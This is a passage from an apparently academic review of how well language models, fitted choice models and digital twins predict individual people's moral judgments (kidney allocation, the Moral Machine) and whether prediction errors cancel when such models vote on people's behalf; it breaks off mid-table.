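Language models learn from the writing of many people, so they might be able to fill the gaps left by one person's few answers. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this with data from McElfresh and colleagues' study of indecision. Each of 132 people had judged 40 pairs of kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers gave eight language models 20 of a person's decisions as examples, then asked them to make the other 20 as that person would. For comparison, they fitted two conventional models to each person's 20 examples.

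In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on the pooled answers of all 132 people, using 30 answers from each. They then tested the models on each person's remaining ten answers.

| Method | Share of choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Eight language models, no examples | 54–64% (average 58.6%) |
| The same models with 20 of the person's answers | 51–64% (average 58.4%) |
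| Decision tree fitted to the person's 20 answers | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person's 20 answers | 82.4% |
| Best language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers | 76.7% |
| Small neural network fitted to everyone's answers | 76.6% |

The examples made no difference on average. Only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained more than two points, and three lost more than two. The small network's 82.4 percent shows that the 20 answers contained enough information about the person, but the prompted models did not use it. They had strong priorities of their own. In a related experiment with 14 fixed pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while each language model, run repeatedly, did so 0.2 to 6 percent of the time.

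The fine-tuned models were given descriptions of the patients but not told who was answering. Like the GPT-2 model that Keswani and colleagues trained on everybody's answers, they could learn only what people tend to choose. The individual networks did about six points better, although the tests used different questions. With three features and 20 answers per person, a person's own choices seem to predict their answers better than everyone else's choices do. On the Moral Machine, which has 18 features or more and about 14 answers per person, other people's choices are probably the better predictor.

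When people could also toss a coin, the fine-tuned models learned to toss one fairly often, but usually in the wrong cases. In more than 60 percent of the cases where the models tossed a coin, the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person tossed one. So a model can match the group's overall rate of indecision and still misrepresent most of its members.

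### Predictions from surveys and interviews

The kidney study used language models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them only 20 bare choices as a description of each person. Other researchers have given models much more information about each person, but most of their tests concern general attitudes and behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about moral dilemmas.

The test closest to moral values used the World Values Survey. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) gave models some of one person's statements about values and asked them to predict that person's judgments on new items. The leading models of the time predicted 55 to 65 percent of these judgments correctly. Demographic information could not replace the person's own statements.

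*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset for building "digital twins", simulations of particular people. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions each, and a final round repeated some experiments to measure how consistent the participants were. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins predict 71.7 percent of a person's answers, about 88 percent of the score people get when they answer again themselves.

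Later tests of the same twins were less favourable. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their twins in 19 further studies and found an average accuracy of 74.8 percent, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 62.9 percent. Twins built from hundreds of personal answers did not do significantly better than twins built from demographics alone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a similar result from the Psych-201 benchmark, where giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

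The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, mostly about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, and answered the main questions again two weeks later. The researchers then had the model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as each person would, without showing it that person's own answers to them.

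| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers, with interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves. By that measure the combined simulation scores 92 percent, but giving everyone the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, would score 75 percent. It is more informative to measure how far a model closes the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and that of people's own repeat answers. Demographics close about 5 percent of the gap, the interview and survey two thirds, and fine-tuning nearly four fifths.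 The accuracy of repeat answers, 79.5 percent, is not a strict upper limit, since a model that predicted everyone's usual answer could do better.

Detailed personal information also made the simulations less generic. When Park and colleagues supplied only demographics, the simulation agreed more often with a simulation of nobody in particular (75 percent) than with the person it was supposed to represent (61 percent). When they supplied interviews and surveys, it agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with the generic simulation (64 percent). A much shorter interview might be enough, since removing a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered the accuracy of the interview-based simulations only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

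The simulated answers were still pulled somewhat towards the average. Their spread was 87 percent of the real spread, up from 70 percent with demographics alone. The simulations also exaggerated how closely attitudes go together. The average strength of correlation between two survey items was 0.12 among participants and 0.21 in the combined simulation. Someone with an unusual combination of views, such as a religious person with otherwise liberal opinions, is therefore at particular risk of having one of those views replaced by a more typical one.

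None of this helped with the task closest to a moral decision. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, which included choosing how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys had the lowest error of any simulation, 0.24, by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

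## Predicting choices in dilemmas unlike those asked

Other people's answers can fill a gap only if somebody has judged the relevant kind of dilemma. A real emergency may involve a bus with fifty people on board, a pedestrian who would probably survive, or a manoeuvre that no questionnaire mentioned. To vote on such a case, an individual moral model has to extrapolate, or predict a person's choice in a dilemma unlike any that person judged. A weighted sum gives a prediction for any case that its features can describe, but the prediction doesn't show whether the person's answers support it.

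### Four ways to be unfamiliar

Suppose a respondent has judged so many dilemmas that chance error no longer matters. In those dilemmas, all the victims were pedestrians, each side had between one and five people, and children always crossed legally. The fitted weights are −0.5 for each death, a further −0.3 for each child, and −0.6 if the victims were crossing legally. The table shows four new dilemmas for this respondent.

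| What is new | Dilemma | Prediction of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of known features | Kill a child crossing illegally or an adult crossing legally | Kill the child (62%) |
| A value outside the range | Kill 50 people crossing illegally or 40 crossing legally | Kill the 40 (over 99.9%) |
| A feature that never varied | Kill a passenger or a pedestrian at a crossing without a signal | Depends on a default |
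| An option never offered | Kill one person, kill another, or let chance decide | Never let chance decide |

In the first dilemma, the model's weights add up to −0.8 for the child's death and −1.1 for the adult's, so it predicts that the respondent would choose the child's death. But the respondent may think that children are not to blame for crossing illegally. In that case, the child's death should score −1.4, and the respondent would choose the adult's death. The earlier answers could not have shown this, because none of them involved a child who crossed illegally.

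The prediction for the second dilemma depends on how much each death beyond five counts. The model gives every death the same weight, so ten extra deaths count for 5 points, far more than the 0.6 for legal crossing. But many people may feel the difference between one death and two more strongly than the difference between 40 and 50. Suppose someone scores n deaths as −1.28 times the natural logarithm of n, which averages about −0.5 per death between one and five. For this person, 50 deaths are worse than 40 by only 0.29 points, which is less than the 0.6 for legal crossing, so they would rather kill the 50.

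These two rules are hard to tell apart within the original range. If one group crosses legally and the other illegally, with one to five people in each, the rules favour the same side in 24 of the 25 combinations of group sizes.

The respondent's answers contain no information about the weight they give to the passenger. A penalty on large weights sets this missing weight to zero, so the model gives each option a probability of 50 percent. A model that pools answers would use the group's average instead. If the group favours pedestrians by 0.4, that model predicts with 66 percent confidence that this respondent would kill the passenger.

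Letting chance decide has no features of its own. A designer could describe it by averaging the two outcomes' features, but its score would then be the average of their scores. That average can't be higher than both scores, so one of the definite choices always scores highest, unless they tie. A person might still prefer chance because it seems fairer.

### What a neural network found in the Moral Machine data

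*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) examines how far people's choices depart from a weighted sum. It expands the comparison between a simple choice model and a neural network in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*. The expanded comparison uses 15,226,477 Moral Machine answers to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. The simple model has 22 adjustable numbers and adds up a value for each character, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The network has more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and could learn any combination of features that improved its predictions.

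With so many dilemmas, the largest gaps between the simple model and people's answers are often flukes, so the researchers then looked for dilemmas where the simple model and the network disagreed most. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 answers were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was between 11 and 26 percent. The network predicted 17 percent for the outlier, and the simple model was right to predict a low figure too.

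Agrawal and colleagues made four rounds of such comparisons and added features to the simple model after each round. They tested all the models on answers that had not been used to fit them.

| Model | Answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties together | 75.6% |
| The same with features from four rounds of comparison | 76.8% |
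| Neural network | 76.8% |
| The most popular answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an upper limit for models that have no information about who is answering, and it is slightly too high because it uses the same answers for fitting and testing. Together, the added features gained only 1.2 points, so a weighted sum does nearly as well as a much more flexible model on ordinary Moral Machine dilemmas.

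But the simple model's errors were concentrated in particular kinds of dilemma, where they could be large. When a person crossing illegally stood in the car's path and an animal crossing legally stood in the other lane, the model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the extra value it gave the person. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70 percent of answers would be to kill the person. The actual figure was 30 percent of 2,541 answers, and the network predicted 27 percent. People seemed to apply a rule that humans come before animals whatever the circumstances.

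The later rounds suggested subtler patterns, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in three new experiments with paid online workers. They published their predictions in advance.

In the first experiment, participants choosing between saving a person and saving a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other people. This gap alone could simply mean that participants value criminals less, which a weighted sum can represent. The evidence for a separate rule comes from the original data, where the model needed an extra feature for dilemmas between criminals and animals even though it already gave criminals their own value.

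The second experiment is harder to reconcile with a weighted sum. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. Adding the adults changes both sums by the same amount, so it should make no difference. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, participants were less willing to spare that side if it included an adult, as though they thought the adult should have known better. The researchers found statistically significant differences in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and no difference in seven of the eight where they predicted none.

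The third concerned crossings without a signal. Participants treated such a crossing as halfway between legal and illegal if the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as if it were illegal when the car was heading for a man or a large person. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people withheld the benefit of the doubt from those they valued less.

All these results describe groups, and a group can depart from a weighted sum even if none of its members does. If a third of people care overwhelmingly about the law and the rest about human life, no single set of weights will fit their combined answers. This could explain some of the findings, but not the one about the added adult. Adding the same person to both sides doesn't affect the choices of anyone who follows a weighted sum, whatever the weights, so the effect can appear in a group only if some of its members don't follow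 one.

### What people say about their own choices

Interviews give more direct evidence about individuals. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient matter, then explained their choices in three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were among those that had divided people in the earlier kidney studies.

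Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise did not weigh a feature in proportion to its size. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child is left behind or two. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered but ignored a difference of two years because it was small.

The importance of a feature could also depend on other features. Two participants counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. When a choice was difficult, eight participants settled it by a single feature, such as years of life gained, while four gave each patient points. Giving points is close to computing a weighted sum. Many participants said that assigning weights best described what they did, but none of them could give precise weights.

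Some of the reasons would lead to different choices if the facts changed. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. If dialysis improved and patients lived for twenty years, these participants would presumably move their cut-off. A model fitted to their earlier choices would keep the old cut-off, because it includes the number of years but not why that number mattered to them.

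Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their answers. A fitted model would treat these answers like any others.

People's explanations do not always match how they decide, and asking for reasons may prompt people to invent them. Keswani and colleagues had only three comparisons from each participant, so they could not check the explanations against many choices. But in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) found similar rules from choices alone, by fitting flexible models to the repeated kidney decisions that Boerstler and colleagues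 had collected. For one participant, going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and the years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Researchers usually test a model on questions they did not use to fit it. This shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorised answers, but the test questions are normally of the same kind as those used for fitting. Kim and colleagues predicted the last five answers of a session from the first eight. Agrawal and colleagues held back a random fifth of the answers, and Cousins and colleagues held back 30 percent of each person's answers.

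Let D be the set of dilemmas in which two models predict different choices. Their scores can differ only because of dilemmas in D, so

|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ share of test dilemmas in D.

If 1 percent of the test dilemmas are in D, the models' scores can differ by at most one percentage point. The models could still give different answers to every dilemma that arises on the road.

Cousins and colleagues simulated people whose decision rules they knew. One simulated person gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise. A linear model predicted 74 percent of this person's choices, and a model that recovered the cut-offs predicted 76 percent. But if two patients have waited 7 and 17 years, the true rule gives each of them one point for waiting,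 while the linear model counts the ten extra years in favour of the second. A designer who looked only at these accuracies might reasonably have chosen the linear model for its simplicity.

For the real participants in the larger of the two kidney studies, a linear model was right 89 percent of the time and the flexible models 89 or 90 percent. These figures are good evidence that both kinds of model can predict more answers to the same sort of question, but they are almost no help in judging which would do better if the patients had, say, ten dependents.

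Dickerson and colleagues compared language models with people on two kinds of dilemma, although the models had not been fitted to those people's answers. When two kidney patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. When the younger patient drank more, people generally still favoured the younger patient, but many of the models favoured the lighter drinker. A test using only the first kind of dilemma would have missed this disagreement.

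Research outside ethics treats prediction beyond the training data as a standard problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models, which score language models' responses by how much people would like them. The paper trains each model on only one area of preferences, then tests it on unused questions from that area and on questions from other areas. In robotics, *GIFT* (2026) warns that a reward learned from people's demonstrations may assign "arbitrary or misleading values" to situations outside the training data.

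The same sort of test would be easy to run on moral models. Researchers could fit a model to Moral Machine dilemmas with up to three people on each side and test it on those with four or five. They could also leave out every dilemma in which children cross illegally, then test the model on those. Accurate predictions for five deaths would not guarantee accurate predictions for fifty, but poor ones would be a clear reason to doubt the model on larger numbers.

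### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine always required visitors to decide who should die. A dispute followed in *Nature* over whether its results would hold if visitors could reject that choice.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine website could not detect a wish to treat lives equally. In their main study, they randomly divided 2,352 people from the United States and Britain into two groups. The sample from each country roughly matched its population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, such as whether to kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. One group had to choose a side, and its answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other group could also choose to treat both sides' lives equally, and most did so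 on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The contrast was greatest for gender. When participants had to choose, 87.7 percent saved women, but when they could treat men and women equally, 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent chose equal treatment for children and the elderly.

People might have liked the third option only because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray gave another 843 Americans a new one, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law.

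In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's choices depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve. The second car's choices also depended on people's age, gender and status. About 90 percent chose the first. Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, their answers might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

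Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that how people are asked can change the result. They point out that Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, whereas the Moral Machine measures how features weigh against one another. They also argue that Moral Machine visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have been among the weakest preferences, but it was among the strongest.

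Their main criticism is that the first two options in the main study mention killing and the third does not. One could describe the third just as accurately by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. The more neutral wording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also published new data. After their 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on those decisions. More than 99 percent of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave usable answers from 585,531 people.

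The slider answers leaned clearly to one side for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and lawful over unlawful crossing, and the midpoint was not the most common position. The midpoint was the most common position for women over men, the fit over the unfit, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course. These preferences had also been weak in the dilemmas. The slider answers differed from the dilemma choices only on social status. Visitors had tended to save people of high status in the dilemmas, but they most often chose equality on the slider.

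The objection about wording does not apply to the sliders, but they have another bias. Each slider started where the visitor's forced choices had put it, so anyone who moved it only partway would still appear to hold the preference those choices implied. The researchers got the same result when they analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but this does not solve the problem of partial adjustment. The visitors had also just made 13 choices and may have wanted to seem consistent. Bigman and Gray's main sample was more representative, but the wording of their questions favoured equality.

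The two sides of the dispute agree on several features. Both found that equal treatment is the most common answer when people can choose it for men and women, the fit and the unfit, or people of high and low status. Both also found that people want to save the larger number. The dispute remains unresolved for age and for lawfulness, where the answer changed with Bigman and Gray's wording.

The features on which both sides agree are already a problem for a voting system. The model by Noothigattu and colleagues has separate weights for male and female athletes and for male and female executives, fitted to forced choices. A visitor who wanted cars to ignore gender could show this only by favouring neither sex across many dilemmas. One session has only two dilemmas that directly compare women with men. A visitor who tossed a coin for each would favour the same sex both times in half of all sessions,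 and would then appear to have a preference.

Equal treatment also differs from the other options because it is a rule about which features may count, not an outcome. A designer can build this rule into a linear model by giving men and women the same weights. The car must still kill somebody, so the decision needs another basis, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

### Different reasons for not choosing

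In the kidney studies, people often chose to toss a coin when they could. McElfresh and colleagues show how this can change who wins a vote. Suppose that patient X beats patient Y by ten votes to six when everyone must choose a patient. When people can also choose a coin toss, X gets four votes, Y gets five and seven people choose the coin. If each coin toss counts as half a vote for each patient, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. But this count assumes that people toss a coin because the patients seem equal, and the experiments by McElfresh and colleagues contradict this as a general rule.

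They therefore wrote several rules as formulas. In each, a person scores the three possible responses, and the chance of response r is

P(r) = e^(Sᵣ) / (e^(S₀) + e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)),

where S₀ is the score for tossing the coin and S₁ and S₂ are the scores for choosing each patient. Let u₁ and u₂ measure the strength of the patients' claims. Someone who tosses a coin when the claims are close has S₁ = u₁ − u₂, S₂ = u₂ − u₁ and S₀ = λ, where λ is a personal threshold. Someone who tosses a coin when both claims are strong has S₁ = u₁, S₂ = u₂ and S₀ = 2·min(u₁, u₂) − λ.

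If both patients have a claim of 3, the first person (with λ = 1) and the second (with λ = 2) each toss the coin 58 percent of the time. If both claims are only 1, the first person still tosses it 58 percent of the time, but the second does so 16 percent of the time. A researcher who had asked only about patients with strong claims could not tell these people apart, and would mispredict one of them when the claims were weaker.

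McElfresh and colleagues fitted these rules and others to each participant's answers. A standard choice model fit best for only 5 of the 106 people who used the coin and 4 of the 132 who had to choose a patient. A small neural network was most often the best fit in both groups, but it does not explain why people hesitate. A designer who adds a coin toss to the questions still has to find out what each person means by choosing it.

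### Outcomes that are only probable

In the Moral Machine, whoever the car hits will die. A real car could only estimate whether it will hit someone and how badly it will injure them. None of the 22 recorded features is a probability, so the fitted weights do not show how a person would weigh a harm that is certain against one that is only possible.

Suppose that staying on course would certainly kill one person, while swerving has a 20 percent chance of killing five. If the software records the number of people in danger, it compares one with five, and with a weight of −0.5 per death the model predicts staying with 98 percent confidence. If the software records the expected number of deaths, both options count as one, and the model predicts each with equal probability. The prediction depends on how the designer chose to describe the options, and the model cannot account for whether a person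 dislikes gambling with lives or would accept a gamble to give everyone a chance.

Risk affects what people want. In four experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice also depended on the perceived risk of injury. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019), 1,638 people judged how cars should act when the consequences were uncertain, and showed a preference for default behaviour. If the default is to stay in lane, the Moral Machine voting model cannot represent this preference, because it has no weight for swerving.

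Most moral decisions on the road concern small risks, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is approaching. An autonomous car makes these decisions all the time but may never have to choose between two certain deaths. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans to choose a car's manoeuvres in everyday traffic. Participants did not simply try to avoid collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

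### Reducing the risk of a wrong extrapolation

One remedy is a model that can represent the rules people use. Cousins and colleagues replace each fixed weight with a function:

P(x chosen over z) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(zᵢ)]),

where xᵢ and zᵢ are the values of feature i in the two options and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. The function hᵢ can be a straight line, which gives the weighted sum again. It can also be a step, so that any number of dependents counts the same, or flatten out as the numbers grow. In a further version, one feature can change the function for another, as with the participant who considered years of life only for patients without dependents.

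Such a model avoids some errors, but it needs more answers. A feature with six possible values may require five numbers instead of one, and the participants in the kidney study had each answered hundreds of questions. With 13 answers, the additional numbers would come almost entirely from a default or from other people's answers. The shape of a function beyond the range of the questions is still a guess. Cousins and colleagues require that each function never reverse direction, which guarantees that fifty deaths are at least as bad as five but does not determine how much worse they are.

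A second remedy is to recognise unfamiliar cases and withhold the prediction. Suppose that the questions varied the features independently, that each answer measured the person's preference with a variance of 1, and that each weight had a variance of 1 before the first answer. The variance of a predicted gap is then

Σₖ dₖ² / (1 + nₖ),

where dₖ is the difference between the new outcomes on feature k, and nₖ is the sum of the squared differences on that feature in the questions already answered. If a person has answered 100 questions with a difference of one death and none about passengers, the uncertainty (the square root of this variance) is 0.1 for one extra death and 1 for being a passenger. A program could easily flag the passenger.

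The calculation would not flag fifty extra deaths so easily. The uncertainty rises to about 5, but the predicted gap rises from 0.5 to 25, so the gap is five times the uncertainty in both cases. The calculation assumes that the straight line continues, so it does not account for the possibility that the line bends. A separate check on whether each value lies within the range of the questions would catch this case.

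New combinations of features are harder to screen for. The Moral Machine can produce millions of dilemmas, so almost all of them would be new to a person who has judged 14, and a program that flagged every new one would be useless. It would be more practical to check only for combinations known to matter, such as children crossing illegally. No check on the recorded features can detect unrecorded features or options that nobody offered.

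The most direct way to replace a guess with evidence is to ask the person again. Keswani and colleagues criticise the usual practice of collecting moral preferences only once, and a second round of questions could focus on the cases a program has flagged. The interview study suggests combining surveys with short conversations, which can bring out a cut-off or a reason that would emerge only slowly from choices alone.

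It also suggests asking people to fill in a missing value that makes two options equally good. For example, someone might say that killing three people who cross illegally is exactly as bad as killing one who crosses legally. In a linear model, that answer sets the weight on legal crossing at twice the weight on a death, whereas a choice between the two outcomes would show only whether the ratio is above or below two. People may find such questions difficult, though, and studies of economic preferences have found that filling in values and choosing between options can give conflicting results.

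When there is no time or no way to ask, the system can leave the decision to a human. Of the 20 people in the interview study, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. One worried that "they don't have my thought process". A hospital can provide this oversight because a doctor has time to look at an unusual case. When a car's brakes fail, there is no time for a human to decide, so the car's designers must choose in advance what it does when the model's prediction has no support. For example, they could have it stay in its lane.

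## Whether errors cancel when the models vote

Moral Machine visitors may be poorly informed about a dilemma or click without much thought, and the models fitted to their answers will then be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues accept this but believe that "much of this noise cancels out" when the system averages the models and holds the vote. If so, the group's decision could be right even though many individual predictions are wrong.

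Suppose 60 percent of voters would choose outcome X and 40 percent outcome Z. If the models mispredict 20 percent of the voters on each side, X loses 12 points to Z and gains 8 back. The predicted split is 56 to 44, and X still wins. Now suppose the models mispredict 30 percent of X's supporters but only 5 percent of Z's. X loses 18 points and gains 2, so Z wins by 56 to 44. In both cases the models predict 80 percent of voters correctly, so measuring individual accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

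In general, if a share p of voters supports X, and the models mispredict a fraction a of them and a fraction b of the others, the predicted share for X is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

When a and b both equal e, X's predicted share differs from one half by (1 − 2e)(p − ½). These errors shrink the majority's lead, but on average they cannot reverse it unless the models are wrong more than half the time. When a and b differ, the errors are one-sided and can reverse it on average even if the models are wrong less than half the time.

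The table shows how often X wins the predicted vote if each voter's model errs independently, so that a mistake about one voter does not make a mistake about another more likely. A tie counts as half a win.

| Number of voters | Models mispredict 20% of each side | Models mispredict 30% of X's side, 5% of Z's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 6% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

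Adding voters removes the element of luck in both columns. In the second column, luck was the only thing that ever let X win.

### Where one-sided errors come from

Selection bias has a similar effect, because it removes more voters from one side before the vote begins. Shrinkage towards a group average usually exaggerates the majority's lead, which leaves the winner unchanged. But it can reverse the result when the minority feels more strongly. If 60 percent of a group have a weight of −0.2 on some feature and 40 percent have a weight of +1, the average is +0.28, and strong shrinkage would move most of the majority's models to the minority's side.

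A missing feature can also bias many models in the same direction. The Moral Machine models have no weight for swerving, so when X requires the car to swerve, they leave out one reason for rejecting X. Any voter who would reject X for that reason may be counted in its favour.

Errors can also fail to cancel when a weighted sum is the wrong kind of rule. For example, the simple model that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to everyone's answers could greatly overestimate how often people would save an animal by killing a person who was crossing illegally. Individual models can fit people better than one shared model, but if most people put humans before animals whatever the circumstances, individual models that use weighted sums may well repeat the mistake.

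Lukewarm support can also keep errors from cancelling. Models more often mispredict people who are close to indifferent, because a small error in the weights can reverse their predicted choice. If X's supporters prefer it only slightly and Z's supporters feel strongly, X will lose more votes to error than Z.

Elections let researchers compare predicted votes with real ones. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two language models predict how respondents to a large American survey had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly predicted about 83 percent of the 2016 votes and 85 percent of the 2020 votes.

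| Claude's error in the Democratic share | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.4 points too low | 10.6 points too low |
| Women | 8.6 points too high | 3.5 points too high |
| All voters | 0.1 points | 3.1 points |

The errors for men and women cancelled almost perfectly in 2016, but only partly in 2020. The method did not ensure that they would cancel, and an error of 3.1 points can change the winner of a close election.

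Taking a majority vote among five attempts did not help, because Claude gave the same prediction every time for more than 99 percent of respondents. Qi and colleagues also tried telling it not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. For 2020, this raised the largest error for any racial group from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Claude had also greatly overestimated how strongly gender indicates party. Removing gender from the profiles cut the larger of the errors for men and women by 42 percent, with no significant loss of accuracy.

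There is also evidence that group decisions can stay accurate despite considerable individual error. According to Qi and colleagues, *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found that AI-generated choices matched human ones more consistently for the group than for individuals, under several voting methods. The two findings are compatible because voting cancels out random inconsistencies but not errors shared by a demographic group.

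### What 40 voters and 98.2 percent can show

In simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, independent errors cancelled. With 30 comparisons per voter, increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised agreement with the true winner from 84.3 to 89.3 percent, so disagreements fell by a factor of 1.47. That is close to the factor of √2, about 1.41, by which doubling the voters should reduce the chance error of an average if errors are independent. With 100 comparisons per voter, disagreements fell by a similar factor, from 7.6 to 5.1 percent. If this continued up to 1.3 million voters, the disagreements would practically disappear.

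But the simulation left out most sources of one-sided error. Each voter's random noise was independent of the others', no feature was missing, a weighted sum was exactly the right rule, and nobody chose whether to take part. The results are good evidence that, under these conditions, a larger electorate compensates for short questionnaires, but the Moral Machine data do not meet them.

The 98.2 percent agreement on the Moral Machine data is between the summary model and a vote of the same fitted models, so it is not evidence that errors cancel. If the fitted models wrongly favour Z by 56 to 44, as in the second example, both methods could elect Z every time and agree 100 percent of the time, even though the real voters prefer X.

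Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test the learning step only on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. But researchers could partly check it on real data, because some Moral Machine dilemmas drew thousands of answers. They could set aside the answers to one such dilemma, fit models to the same visitors' other answers, and compare the share of models choosing each option with the share of visitors who chose it. With 2,500 visitors, chance would move the visitors' share by only about one percentage point, so a ten-point gap would be clear evidence of one-sided error. This would test the learning step directly, but only for popular dilemmas and people who visited the site.

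### Which voting rules tolerate errors

The food donation project has only a few dozen voters, so it cannot rely on a large electorate to cancel errors. It also keeps the individual models separate, so the choice of voting rule matters. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the voters' true ones.

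They assume that each voter has a true ranking of the options and that the model predicts a noisy version of it. The noise follows a formula known as the Mallows model:

P(predicted ranking) = φᵈ / C.

Here d is the number of pairs of options that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With φ = 0.5, each additional wrong pair halves the probability. Two options next to each other in the true ranking change places with probability φ/(1 + φ), which is one third in this case, while options further apart change places less often. Researchers normally use the Mallows model for voters who are all trying to identify one correct ranking, but Kahng and colleagues give each voter their own correct ranking.

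They proved that the Borda count is robust to this noise. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that the predicted vote reverses them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required lead grows slightly faster than the distance between two options in a voter's ranking at which the models reach their measured accuracy. In the food project, the models predicted about 90 percent of pairwise comparisons correctly, which is more impressive for options that a voter ranks side by side than for options 30 places apart.

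Kahng and colleagues' second result concerns voting rules, such as Copeland's, that adopt the order given by head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent order. They proved that for any level of noise and any number of options from three up, some electorates with large majorities on every pair will almost certainly get a different order when the models replace the voters. Adding voters makes this more likely.

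A small profile based on their proof shows how this happens. 55 percent of the voters rank three food pantries in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The noise has φ = 0.5, and there are enough voters that chance variation is negligible.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 55% | 47% |
| Prefer A to C | 55% | 57% |
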